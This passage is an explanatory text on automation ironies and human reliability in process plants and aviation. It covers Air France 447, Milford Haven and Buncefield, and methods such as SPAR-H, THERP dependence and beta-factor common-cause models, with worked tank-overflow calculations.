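Her advice depends on how much time a failure allows. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. If the process can wait several minutes, an operator can work out what is wrong and respond. For somewhat faster failures, operators can gain time with responses practised on a realistic simulator until they need no thought. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She concluded that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

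An operator can be relied on to respond when the fuel tank fills at 9 centimetres a minute, if the alarm is set low enough to leave time to act. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an erroneous MCAS activation within four seconds, but Bainbridge wanted automatic protection for failures that leave people so little time.

Bainbridge also advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until it can no longer compensate. The autopilot at Schiphol hid the loss of speed by holding the approach path. People's performance tends to decline gradually under strain, which is often considered an advantage over machines, but Bainbridge did not want computers to copy this because gradual failure is hard to notice.

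Her paper is an argument supported by a few early experiments, and it has held up well. In a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch concluded that the problems in the original paper remained unresolved. An accident over the Atlantic in 2009 illustrates most of them.

### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. It was at 35,000 feet, near the top of a slightly turbulent cloud layer. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about ten minutes earlier, and the less experienced of the two remaining co-pilots was flying.

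Ice crystals then likely blocked the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure the aircraft's airspeed. The BEA inferred this in its final report because the measured speeds suddenly stopped agreeing. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 a.m., followed by the automatic thrust control.

The flight-control computers also changed their control law, the set of rules that turns a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The normal law prevents a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall. This requires reliable speed readings, so the computers switched to an alternate law without that protection. The aircraft now needed active correction to keep its wings level, but in pitch it would have stayed close to level flight with hardly any input.

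The pilot flying announced almost at once that he had the controls. The aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right within two seconds, and while correcting the roll he pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed.

Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other co-pilot correctly said that they had lost the speeds. He then turned to the screen that lists faults. It showed several consequences of the problem, including the loss of automatic thrust and the new control law, but had no message about the disagreement between the airspeeds. He noticed the climb and told the pilot flying to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

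The stall warning, which had sounded briefly at the start, began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying set maximum thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and started to fall. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, it was descending at roughly 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still high. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and everyone on board died.

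The crew had much less time than this to save the aircraft. Within a minute, it had left the range of speeds and angles in which it could fly normally. After about two minutes, according to the BEA, only an extremely determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered. The left speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds and was correct again before the continuous stall warning began, but the pilots had no indication of which display to trust.

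The stall warning became misleading later in the fall. It depended on the measured angle of attack, and the computers rejected that measurement whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. The stall was so deep that the measured speed fell below this limit, and the warning stopped after 54 seconds. When the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down, the speed and angle readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling up, which was the wrong action but silenced the warning. The misleading warning probably did not decide the outcome, because the aircraft was already almost beyond recovery, but it made the captain's diagnosis much harder.

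Nobody in the cockpit mentioned the stall, so the investigators could only suggest why the crew did not recognise it. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have masked other sounds. The guidance bars on the pilots' displays disappeared and came back, and at times they indicated that the nose should go up. The pilot flying also seems to have feared that the aircraft was going too fast, since he reduced thrust twice and tried to extend the speedbrakes. He had been taught in theory lessons that shaking could be a sign of excessive speed as well as of a stall, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall.

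The autopilot failed obviously, with a loud alarm, and the crew reacted immediately. But they knew only that it had disconnected, and they also needed to know why. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously is therefore incomplete, because operators must also be able to identify the cause. The handover took only a few seconds, but the crew did not correctly understand what the aircraft was doing, and neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude.

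The legal argument about responsibility has lasted much longer than the investigation. A French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter in 2023, but the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both on 21 May 2026. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", fined each the maximum €225,000, and faulted the lower court for ignoring the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. Airbus said it would appeal. Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026) reports that the prosecution had concentrated on poor training and a failure to follow up earlier incidents. The BEA's report, which did not apportion blame because its purpose was to prevent another accident, lists both of these factors along with the pilots' inputs and their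 failure to recognise the stall.

### Alarm floods at Milford Haven

The Air France crew faced a handful of competing warnings, but operators of a large process plant may face hundreds, because engineers usually set each alarm for one fault in an otherwise normal plant. When a valve sticks shut, the flow beyond it falls, the level behind it rises and the pressure changes in several vessels. Each change sets off its own alarm, so the alarm for the original fault is one line in a long list.

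This happened at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994. Lightning started a fire in the morning and disturbed several units. The operators tried to keep one unit running, but one of its outlet valves was shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up and entered the pipework to the flare, which was meant to burn off gas. The pipe broke about five hours after the lightning strike, releasing about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded. Twenty-six people were injured, none seriously.

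Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) counted 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, one every 2.4 seconds, for two operators to recognise, acknowledge and act on. If each alarm took one operator only 10 seconds, the pair would have needed 23 minutes to deal with them all. In its guidance, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body, considers about ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major disturbance manageable.

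HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* criticised the number of alarms, control-panel graphics that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. An overview might have shown the operators that more liquid was entering one part of the plant than was leaving it. They had hours to discover this, so the failure was not too fast for people to respond to, but extra time helps only if people can use it to find the cause.

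### Experiments on monitoring and takeover

Accidents show that handovers can fail, but not how often they fail or how much automation worsens people's performance in them. Experiments can measure both, at least for simple tasks.

Norman Mackworth ran the classic study of monitoring in the 1940s, after wartime radar operators had missed targets. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps. About a dozen times every half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and over a quarter in each later half hour, with little change after the early rise.

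An operator with other work to do can miss far more. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave 24 volunteers a simple flight simulation in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. The automation sometimes missed a fault, and the volunteers had to catch it. Those whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33 per cent of these faults, while those whose automation alternated between high and low reliability caught about 82 per cent. In a second experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch caught faults very well. The volunteers could therefore see the faults, but the automation's constant reliability had led them to direct their attention elsewhere.

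People seem to notice failures better when they take part in control. Strauch describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller. This supports Bainbridge's claim that monitoring leaves an operator with a poorer sense of the system's current state.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. The degree is higher if the automation does more of the work or takes over later stages of it. The stages are gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. As the degree rose, people performed better while the automation worked and worse when it failed, and they understood the situation less well. These drawbacks were most likely to appear once the automation moved from interpreting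 information to choosing actions. At the fuel tank, a screen that predicts when the tank will be full interprets information, while a controller that decides when to close the valve chooses an action. The analysis relied largely on the direction and statistical significance of the effects, so it is better evidence that the trade-off exists than of its size.

The trade-off may also not apply everywhere. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported in 2020 that they did not find it among licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Many of the earlier experiments used students and simple tasks. Trained crews may compensate for some of the effect, or the full-scale simulator may add so much variation that the effect is hard to detect. This result is a good reason not to apply laboratory figures directly to a reactor control room.

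Research on automated driving has produced the most measurements of takeover time, the interval between a request or hazard and the driver's first response. A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues covered 129 studies and 520 average takeover times. These averages ranged from under one second to nearly twenty, with a mean of about 2.7 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 75 metres in that time. Drivers responded more slowly if they were holding a phone or tablet or looking at another task, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had already taken over in the same experiment.

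Three seconds' warning may not be enough even though drivers take over in 2.7 seconds on average, because designers have to allow for the slowest drivers. Touching the brake quickly is also weak evidence that a driver has understood the road. The pilot of Air France 447, for example, took over quickly but misunderstood what the aircraft was doing.

### People as a source of safety

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue against trying to make operators behave more predictably. Designers and procedure writers work from an imagined version of a job, which always differs from the job as people do it. People constantly vary their performance to adapt to conditions that the designer did not foresee. Hollnagel and Dekker therefore call this variability "an indispensable asset" and warn that attempts to suppress it can make a system worse.

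One of their examples comes from operating theatres. Anaesthetic teams received a new computerised monitor for patients on heart-bypass machines, but its standard set-up did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The device succeeded partly because the technicians worked through a long sequence of steps before each operation to rearrange the screen.

Before Air France 447 crashed in 2009, other crews had also lost their airspeed readings in cruise. The BEA found that they had never applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and that many had dismissed the stall warning as false. Yet their aircraft had not strayed far from their flight paths. These crews coped without the official procedure, much as Hollnagel and Dekker would expect. But because they coped, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities did not notice that crews were not using the procedure,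 and assumed that it controlled the risk.

Hollnagel and Dekker offer cases and reasoning rather than a measured effect, which would be hard to obtain because successful adaptations rarely leave a record. They argue persuasively that stricter compliance cannot deal with events that no procedure covers. They are less helpful about how to keep useful variation while preventing harmful variation. The same freedom allowed earlier crews to leave the controls mostly alone and one pilot to hold the nose up for most of a minute.

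### Manual practice, adaptive automation and displays

Bainbridge's first suggestion for preserving skill was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. The evidence is encouraging but varies by skill. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly sound even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Practice at holding a steady course would therefore not maintain many of the skills that pilots lose. Airline pilots also rarely fly by hand at cruising altitude, as the pilots of Air France 447 had to.

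Adaptive automation changes the division of work during operation, for example by giving a task back to a person who has stopped paying attention to it. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with the same kind of flight simulation as before. Midway through the experiment, they returned the engine gauges to some volunteers for ten minutes, then automated them again. Afterwards, those volunteers caught significantly more automation failures than people who had relied on automation throughout. The benefit came from a short, planned period of manual control, which a plant could schedule without sophisticated measurement of the operator's attention.

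Automation that adjusts itself to the operator's workload is harder to get right. Bainbridge reports one study in which computer help made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's. In other studies, an autopilot helped in a busy cockpit simulator, but manual control was better for a single simple task. An unexpected transfer of work would itself be a handover, and Bainbridge warns that people must always know which tasks the computer has taken. Otherwise the team will have the same confusion as a human crew with no clear division of responsibility.

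Better displays could have addressed specific failures in these accidents. Air France 447 had no direct display of the angle of attack and no message that its airspeed readings differed. At Milford Haven, the operators needed an overview and a way to separate causes from consequences. Software can suppress alarms that follow predictably from an earlier one, but it must not suppress signs of a second fault.

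Displays can also recreate the original problem. Bainbridge observed that a screen designed for normal running may conceal an abnormal condition, and that operators who depend on computer-generated displays may be lost if the computer fails. She recommended separate wiring for the most important readings. She also wondered whether a display that is too easy to read might stop people from learning how the process works, since people remember information better if they have had to think about it. If so, designing a display for quick reactions conflicts with designing it to build understanding.

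### What simulators leave out

Most of these experiments took place in simulators, as does most training for rare emergencies. Simulators let operators practise dangerous faults safely and repeatedly, but they cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, and engineers may not know how a plant would behave in an extreme state it has never entered. Bainbridge therefore argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

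Surprise is also difficult to simulate. The co-pilots of Air France 447 had practised an unreliable-airspeed exercise a few months before the accident, but it did not include the many fault messages they saw in the accident itself. They had trained for stalls at about 10,000 feet, expecting the warning and with their response prepared. The BEA concluded that such training could not reproduce the startle of a real failure or its effect on how two pilots work together. It also thought that recreating every combination of signals that a loss of airspeed readings can produce would be difficult, perhaps impossible.

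Casner and colleagues measured part of this gap in 2013 by testing 18 airline pilots in a 747 simulator. The pilots responded well and consistently to stalls and other emergencies when these were presented as in their training. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more from pilot to pilot. Less predictable training could narrow the gap, but even the pilots in this study knew they were in a simulator.

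Experiments on drivers have a similar limitation. A volunteer testing an automated car in a laboratory expects something to happen within the hour, whereas the owner of such a car may have driven for months without a failure, so measured takeover times are probably too short. The absence of danger could have the opposite effect, since a volunteer may take risks or pay less attention than someone in real danger. Recordings of real takeovers avoid both problems, but they contain few of the emergencies that matter most.

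## Calculating how often people and backups fail together

The experiments on monitoring and takeover measured how people perform one task at a time. To estimate how often a plant will have an accident, a risk analyst has to combine these figures with the failure rates of controllers, alarms and trips. The calculation is simple if the failures are independent, but it is harder, and the estimated accident rate is usually higher, if one fault can disable several protections or one mistake makes the next more likely.

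### The tank's accident frequency

Suppose that the fuel tank's filling controller fails to stop a delivery 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An operator who hears the high-level alarm fails to stop the flow in time on one occasion in 10, and the separate trip fails on one occasion in 100. The tank overflows only if all three fail during the same delivery, so the frequency is

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

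or once in 10,000 years. Only the controller's figure is a frequency. The other two are probabilities that apply each time the controller fails.

The multiplication is valid only if each probability still holds after the earlier protections have failed. The operator's 0.1 assumes that an alarm sounds, but a stuck gauge silences the alarm as well as misleading the controller. The operator then has no reason to act and is almost certain to fail:

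0.1 per year × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year.

The tank now overflows once in 1,000 years, ten times as often, although every component is as reliable as before.

This assumes that a stuck gauge causes every controller failure. If the gauge causes only a fifth of the failures and the alarm works in the rest, the frequency is 0.02 × 1 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00028 per year. That is still nearly three times the original figure, and the gauge accounts for most of it.

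The trip's probability of 0.01 also depends on an assumption about how often it is tested. Suppose the trip breaks once in 50 years on average and a technician tests it once a year. A break then stays hidden for about six months on average, so the trip is out of order about 1 per cent of the time (0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01). With a test every five years, it would be out of order about 5 per cent of the time, and the tank would overflow about five times as often.

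A probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant combines a great many such products. The risk of the AP1000, a reactor with passive cooling, is calculated the same way.

### Buncefield

A real tank overflowed in much the same way in 2005 at the Buncefield depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London. *Buncefield*, a report by the Competent Authority (the two British regulators that jointly investigated the accident), identifies a stuck gauge and an inoperative high-level switch as the technical causes.

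Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres, began to receive unleaded petrol from a pipeline at 6:50 p.m. on 10 December. At 3:05 the next morning its gauge stuck, so the level on the control-room screen stopped rising while the tank kept filling. The tank had three alarms set at different levels, but all used the gauge's signal and none sounded. The separate switch should then have closed the pipeline valves and set off its own alarm, but it did not respond. Petrol began to spill from vents in the roof at 5:37.

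The petrol formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and people outside the depot noticed it and alerted the staff, and someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01. The alarm started a firewater pump, which probably sparked and ignited the cloud. By then over 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire engulfed over 20 tanks and lasted five days. Nobody died, but the neighbouring industrial estate was fairly quiet because it was early on a Sunday.

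The supervisors had two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the overflow, but they had no cue to act. They usually waited for an alarm before acting. The screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack. The supervisors also had no direct reading of the pipeline's flow and did not know that it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. The red emergency stop button on the screen would not have helped, because nobody had ever connected it.

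The switch had failed because of a missing padlock. The model could detect either a high level or a low one, and it had a lever for testing both functions. Raising the lever tested the high-level function and lowering it tested the low-level function, but on a tank that needed only high-level protection, lowering it disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in the middle, working position. The installers seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. After a routine test, which was meant to reveal latent faults, the lever could therefore stay in the lower position or fall into it, leaving the switch disabled.

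The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, about once a week. At that rate it would stick 50 times a year, compared with 0.1 controller failures a year in the example above. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called the maintenance contractor, who never properly identified the cause.

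The site's trips were also much less reliable than one failure in 100 demands. In April 2004 the staff knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank and did not get a replacement until July. A neighbouring petrol tank ran without a working switch for at least nine months. While a switch is not working, the trip is certain to fail, and the overflow rate in the shared-gauge calculation rises from 0.001 a year to 0.1, or one overflow every ten years.

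The same contractor maintained the gauge and installed the switch, and the same managers failed to track the faults in both. A diagram of the equipment would have shown the two protections as independent, because they shared no physical parts. The containing walls around the tanks also leaked, mainly because their joints lacked fire-resistant seals. Staff had seen leaks in one wall before the accident, but nobody had repaired them. The Competent Authority attributed all these weaknesses to poor management, a shared cause that a calculation based on separate component failures leaves out.

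A panel of the US National Academies described this limitation in the 1980s, when it advised the nuclear regulator on research after Three Mile Island. It argued that calculated probabilities can be correct only if people run the plant as the analysts assumed. Analysts seldom write those assumptions into training and procedures, so the way people run the plant can gradually depart from them without anyone recalculating the risk.

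### Estimating human error with SPAR-H

The operator's failure probability of 0.1 was invented for the example. Analysts estimate such figures for real tasks using methods called human reliability analysis. One widely used method is SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), which the NRC published in a 2005 manual. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains how to apply it.

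The analyst first decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting confusing readings to deciding to act. Its nominal error probability, which applies under ordinary conditions, is 0.01. Action means carrying out the decision, for example by pressing a button or turning a dial, and its nominal error probability is 0.001. Almost every task in a risk assessment includes both.

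The analyst then rates eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier. The table gives the manual's multipliers for diagnosis under three of these conditions.

| Condition | Worst | Poor | Nominal | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | Inadequate: failure is certain | Barely adequate: 10 | 1 | Extra: 0.1; expansive: 0.01 |
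| Stress | Extreme: 5 | High: 2 | 1 | None |
| Displays and controls | Missing or misleading: 50 | Poor: 10 | 1 | Good: 0.5 |

Analysts rate time by comparing how long the operator has with how long the task takes. If a tank will overflow in five minutes and the nearest valve is eight minutes away, the time is inadequate and the error probability is 1, whatever the operator's skill.

Suppose instead that the operator has barely enough time, is under high stress and has poor displays. The combined multiplier is 10 × 2 × 10 = 200. Multiplying the nominal diagnosis probability by 200 gives 2, which is impossible for a probability. If three or more conditions are worse than nominal, the manual therefore applies a correction. With N for the nominal probability and M for the combined multiplier, the corrected error probability is

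N × M ÷ (N × (M − 1) + 1).

For diagnosis, this is 2 ÷ (0.01 × 199 + 1) = 2 ÷ 2.99, or about 0.67. The formula multiplies the odds of an error rather than its probability, so the probability stays below one however large the multiplier is. The nominal odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 200 gives 200 to 99, which is again a probability of about 0.67.

The three multipliers are the same for action, so its error probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.17. SPAR-H adds the error probabilities for diagnosis and action, giving 0.84 for the whole task. If 0.84 replaces 0.1 in the original tank calculation, the overflow frequency rises from 0.0001 to 0.00084 per year, close to the 0.001 per year expected with no alarm.

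The manual's rule for when to apply the correction can give a less stressed operator a higher probability of error. If stress is nominal but the time and displays are still poor, only two conditions are worse than nominal, so the correction does not apply. The probability of a diagnosis error is then 0.01 × 100 = 1, compared with 0.67 for an operator who is also stressed. Applying the correction anyway would give about 0.50, which is more sensible.

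The ratings also require judgement. Whaley and colleagues warn analysts against counting one influence twice, for instance by marking a task down for complexity and again for the extra time the complexity takes. They also warn against relying on precise time estimates. Time for diagnosis counts as "extra" only above 30 minutes, so an estimate of 31 minutes instead of 29 could make the error probability ten times smaller, though nobody can estimate the time that accurately.

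Filling in the worksheet mechanically for Buncefield can give a far too optimistic estimate. The misleading displays give a multiplier of 50, but the supervisors had two and a half hours, which could count as expansive time and give a multiplier of 0.01. The estimated probability of failed diagnosis is then 0.01 × 50 × 0.01 = 0.005, or one in 200. The multiplication treats time and displays as separate influences, but extra time is of little use to people who have no sign that anything is wrong. A careful analyst would notice this problem, though nothing in the calculation reveals it.

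The multipliers have an uncertain basis. The manual did not clearly explain where they came from, so Boring and Blackman wrote *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (2007). Most of the multipliers go back to THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the NRC.

### When one error makes another more likely

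Suppose the depot adds a supervisor to check the operator's work, and each of them misses a problem one time in 10. If their errors were independent, both would miss it one time in 100. But the supervisor may trust the operator, look at the same screen or share the operator's mistaken idea of which tank is filling.

THERP accounts for this by raising the probability of a second error after a first. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence based on whether the same people are involved, how close together the tasks are in time and place, and whether new information arrives between them. In the table, N is the probability that the second person fails when the first has not.

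| Dependence | Probability of the second error | If N = 0.01 | If N = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The low-dependence formula can be written as 1/20 + (19/20) × N. In one case out of 20, the first error makes the second certain, and in the other 19 the second person fails at the usual rate, N. Under high dependence, the first error makes the second certain half the time.

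With high dependence, the operator and supervisor both miss the problem with probability 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055. The supervisor reduces the risk by 45%, whereas an independent checker would reduce it by 90%. Even with low dependence, the chance that the checker errs after the operator has erred is at least one in 20, however skilled the checker is. If both people rely on the same stuck gauge, dependence is close to complete and the checker adds almost no protection.

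Swain and Guttmann chose the fractions 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 by judgement rather than measurement. The fractions are useful mainly because they stop an analyst from multiplying several small error probabilities into a tiny one when the same crew, with the same misunderstanding, would make all the errors.

### Shared failures in equipment

The beta-factor model treats equipment in a similar way. It divides each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect all its copies at once. Beta (β) is the fraction of failures that affect all the copies.

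Suppose the depot installs two identical trips, each failing once in 100 demands. If the failures were independent, the two would fail together once in 10,000 demands. Now let β be 0.1, so that one failure in ten comes from a shared cause, such as a design flaw, a cold spell or a technician who makes the same mistake on both.

The shared failures have a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per demand. That leaves 0.009 for the separate failures of each trip. Both trips fail with probability

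0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081,

or about once in 900 demands. The shared cause accounts for 93 per cent of this total. The depot has therefore gained a factor of about nine from the second trip, not the factor of 100 that the simple multiplication promised.

A third identical trip would make almost no difference. The probability of all three failing independently would be 0.009³, which is less than one in a million, but the probability of a shared failure would stay at 0.001. With only two trips, reducing β to 0.02, perhaps by using a different type of sensor and a different maintenance team, would lower the probability that both fail to about one in 3,400.

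Beta is hard to estimate because shared failures are rare. An analyst usually has to use data from other plants and decide whether their faults could happen at this one. The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every copy, whereas a cold spell might jam only two of three float switches. More detailed models separate partial failures from total ones, but they need even more data.

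### Identical software

Two mechanical trips from the same factory still differ slightly. One may rust sooner or have a weaker spring. But two exact copies of a program normally give the same output if they receive the same inputs in the same state, even if that output is wrong. For a fault in the program, β is therefore close to 1.

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 is an example. The rocket carried two identical guidance units, one as a backup, and both ran software from the slower Ariane 4. A number related to the rocket's sideways speed became too large for the space the program had reserved for it. The backup unit shut down, and the main unit shut down less than a tenth of a second later for the same reason. The rocket broke up within a minute of launch. The backup would have protected the rocket against a broken circuit in the main unit, but not against a fault in the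 software they shared.

Suppose that each trip at the tank has a failure probability of 0.01, including 0.002 from a software fault that appears only when the level rises in a particular way. Two trips with the same software then fail together about once in 480 demands, even if their other failures are independent. The software fault contributes 0.002 to the joint failure probability, and the other failures contribute only 0.008², or 0.000064.

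The 0.002 is itself hard to justify. Mechanical parts wear out, and engineers can count the failures across many copies over many years. Software fails when it receives an input that its programmers handled wrongly, so its failure rate depends on how often such inputs occur. A thousand successful tests with ordinary deliveries provide little evidence about an unusual one. Past failures are also a weak guide to future ones, because programmers usually fix a fault once they find it.

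Having separate teams write the programs helps, but it does not make their failures independent. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification. In a million tests, programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. Some parts of a problem are difficult for everybody, so different people can make mistakes in the same places. An error in the shared specification can also affect every program.

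The same concern arises for a fleet of machines that all run one trained model.

### Testing the methods against real crews

Equipment failure rates come partly from counting failures. Human error probabilities have a weaker basis, so researchers tested the methods used to estimate them by asking analysts to predict how real control-room crews would perform in simulated accidents.

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) summarizes the lessons of the first large test, which took place at a research simulator in Halden, Norway, with 14 crews of licensed operators. Thirteen teams of analysts took part, according to *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018). The teams predicted how likely crews were to fail at particular actions and which conditions would cause them trouble, without knowing the results. The NRC lists nine actions in scenarios where a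 steam generator tube broke, which lets reactor water leak into the steam system, and four in scenarios where the plant lost its feedwater.

The predictions were not very accurate. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* summarises them as too optimistic in one accident scenario and too pessimistic in another, with a spread of nearly a factor of a thousand. A single correction could not fix errors in both directions. The summary attributes part of the problem to a lack of clear guidance, which left analysts to analyse the scenarios in their own ways, and to a depth that depended largely on their knowledge and experience.

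Fourteen crews are enough to expose a badly wrong prediction about a difficult task, but too few to check a small probability. If all 14 crews succeed, the true failure probability could be as high as 19 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Predictions of one failure in 100 and one in 10,000 would both fit that result. The researchers therefore also compared the predicted and observed difficulty of the actions, and checked whether the analysts had identified the right causes. Those comparisons are probably more informative than the probabilities, because a plant can improve a confusing display without knowing exactly how many errors it causes.

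In the international study, all but one of the methods had been applied by only one team, so a poor prediction could have come from the method or from the people using it. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by assigning several teams to each method, and used operating crews on an American plant's simulator. Teams using the same method could still reach quite different answers, partly because they had understood the scenario differently. A standard worksheet makes the arithmetic consistent, but analysts can still disagree about what the operators will see and believe.

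The NRC has since developed a method that models mental processes such as perception, understanding and decision-making in more detail (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*). This may help analysts find why an error is likely, but it also requires more data on how often each process fails.

These results are a good reason to avoid designs that depend heavily on an estimate of how often a person will fail. In the original tank calculation, even an operator who always fails raises the overflow frequency only tenfold, because the trip still works independently. If the operator were the only protection after the controller, a hundredfold error in the estimate of operator failure could cause a hundredfold error in the calculated accident frequency.

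### Digital control rooms

Much of the data behind the older methods comes from control rooms with fixed gauges and switches. Operators in newer plants use screens, menus and computerised procedures, which remove some errors and make new ones possible. In *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026) looked for the new errors in 59 reported events at Chinese nuclear plants between 2021 and 2025.

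Several of the events involved mistakes that would be easy to make. In one, an operator thought the symbol "O" on a valve meant closed when it meant open, and carried out the wrong step. In another, a newly assigned operator pressed the wrong button on a crowded panel. In a third, the procedure gave an outdated equipment label, and the worker had to search among cabinets that looked alike.

Interface problems played a part in 22 of the 59 events, or 37 per cent. The abstract's higher figure of 42.6 per cent covers only 47 of the less serious events. People departed from the procedure, or the procedure was deficient, in 86 per cent of the events with interface problems and 73 per cent of the others. The odds of either procedural problem were about 2.35 times as high when the interface was involved. But with so few events, a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.24).

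The way the researchers selected and coded the events also limits the result. They had no record of the many times operators used the same screens without trouble, so the data cannot give an error probability. They also counted an interface problem only if there was evidence that it had affected what someone perceived or did, which makes interface problems and procedural errors more likely to appear together.

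Xiao and colleagues also asked six graduate students with some training in plant operation to check readings on a simulator that included deliberate traps, such as nearly identical labels and readings scattered across several windows. The students made 22 errors in 518 checks, or 4.2 per cent, and the most common error was confusing similar names or codes. This rate is over four times SPAR-H's nominal probability for diagnosis, but the figures are not really comparable. The participants were students, and the study had no trap-free version of the task with which to estimate how many errors the displays caused.

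The study's main contribution is to show how screens and procedures can fail together. If a procedure and a screen use different names for the same valve, each may look acceptable on its own, and an analyst who rates them separately may miss the mismatch. Turning this observation into a reliable multiplier would require a larger study that uses licensed operators and counts successful tasks.

### Why wrong actions are hard to include

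Most of these methods work best for errors of omission, because analysts can find those from a list of required steps but have no such list for errors of commission. SPAR-H cannot solve this problem because it only estimates the probability of errors the analyst has already identified. It gives no guidance on finding errors or adding them to the risk model, as Whaley and colleagues explain, so a wrong action that nobody thinks of adds nothing to the calculated risk.

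Wrong actions can also break the assumption that the protections are independent. An operator who forgets to close the tank's valve leaves the trip working, but one who believes the trip is giving a false alarm may disable it, as the operators at Three Mile Island reduced the water injection that was keeping the fuel covered. The same mistaken belief may then affect every later decision, so treating each decision as an independent chance to recover would make the plant look safer than it is.

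Analysts use ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), a method from the 1990s, to look for such errors by searching for situations in which a wrong action would seem right. For example, they might ask which combination of readings would persuade a trained operator to switch off the trip. This is better than asking which button someone might press at random, but it takes detailed knowledge of the plant and its operators. Analysts also rely on expert judgement for the probabilities.

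Even a rare wrong action can greatly increase the risk. In the shared-gauge example, the tank overflows 0.001 times a year. Suppose that in 2 per cent of controller failures the operator misreads the situation and disables the trip. This adds 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 overflows a year, so the total roughly triples. An analyst who considered only omissions would miss two-thirds of the risk. But the 2 per cent is a guess, and the depot could run for decades without enough controller failures to check it.

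## How passive shutdown and cooling work, and how they fail

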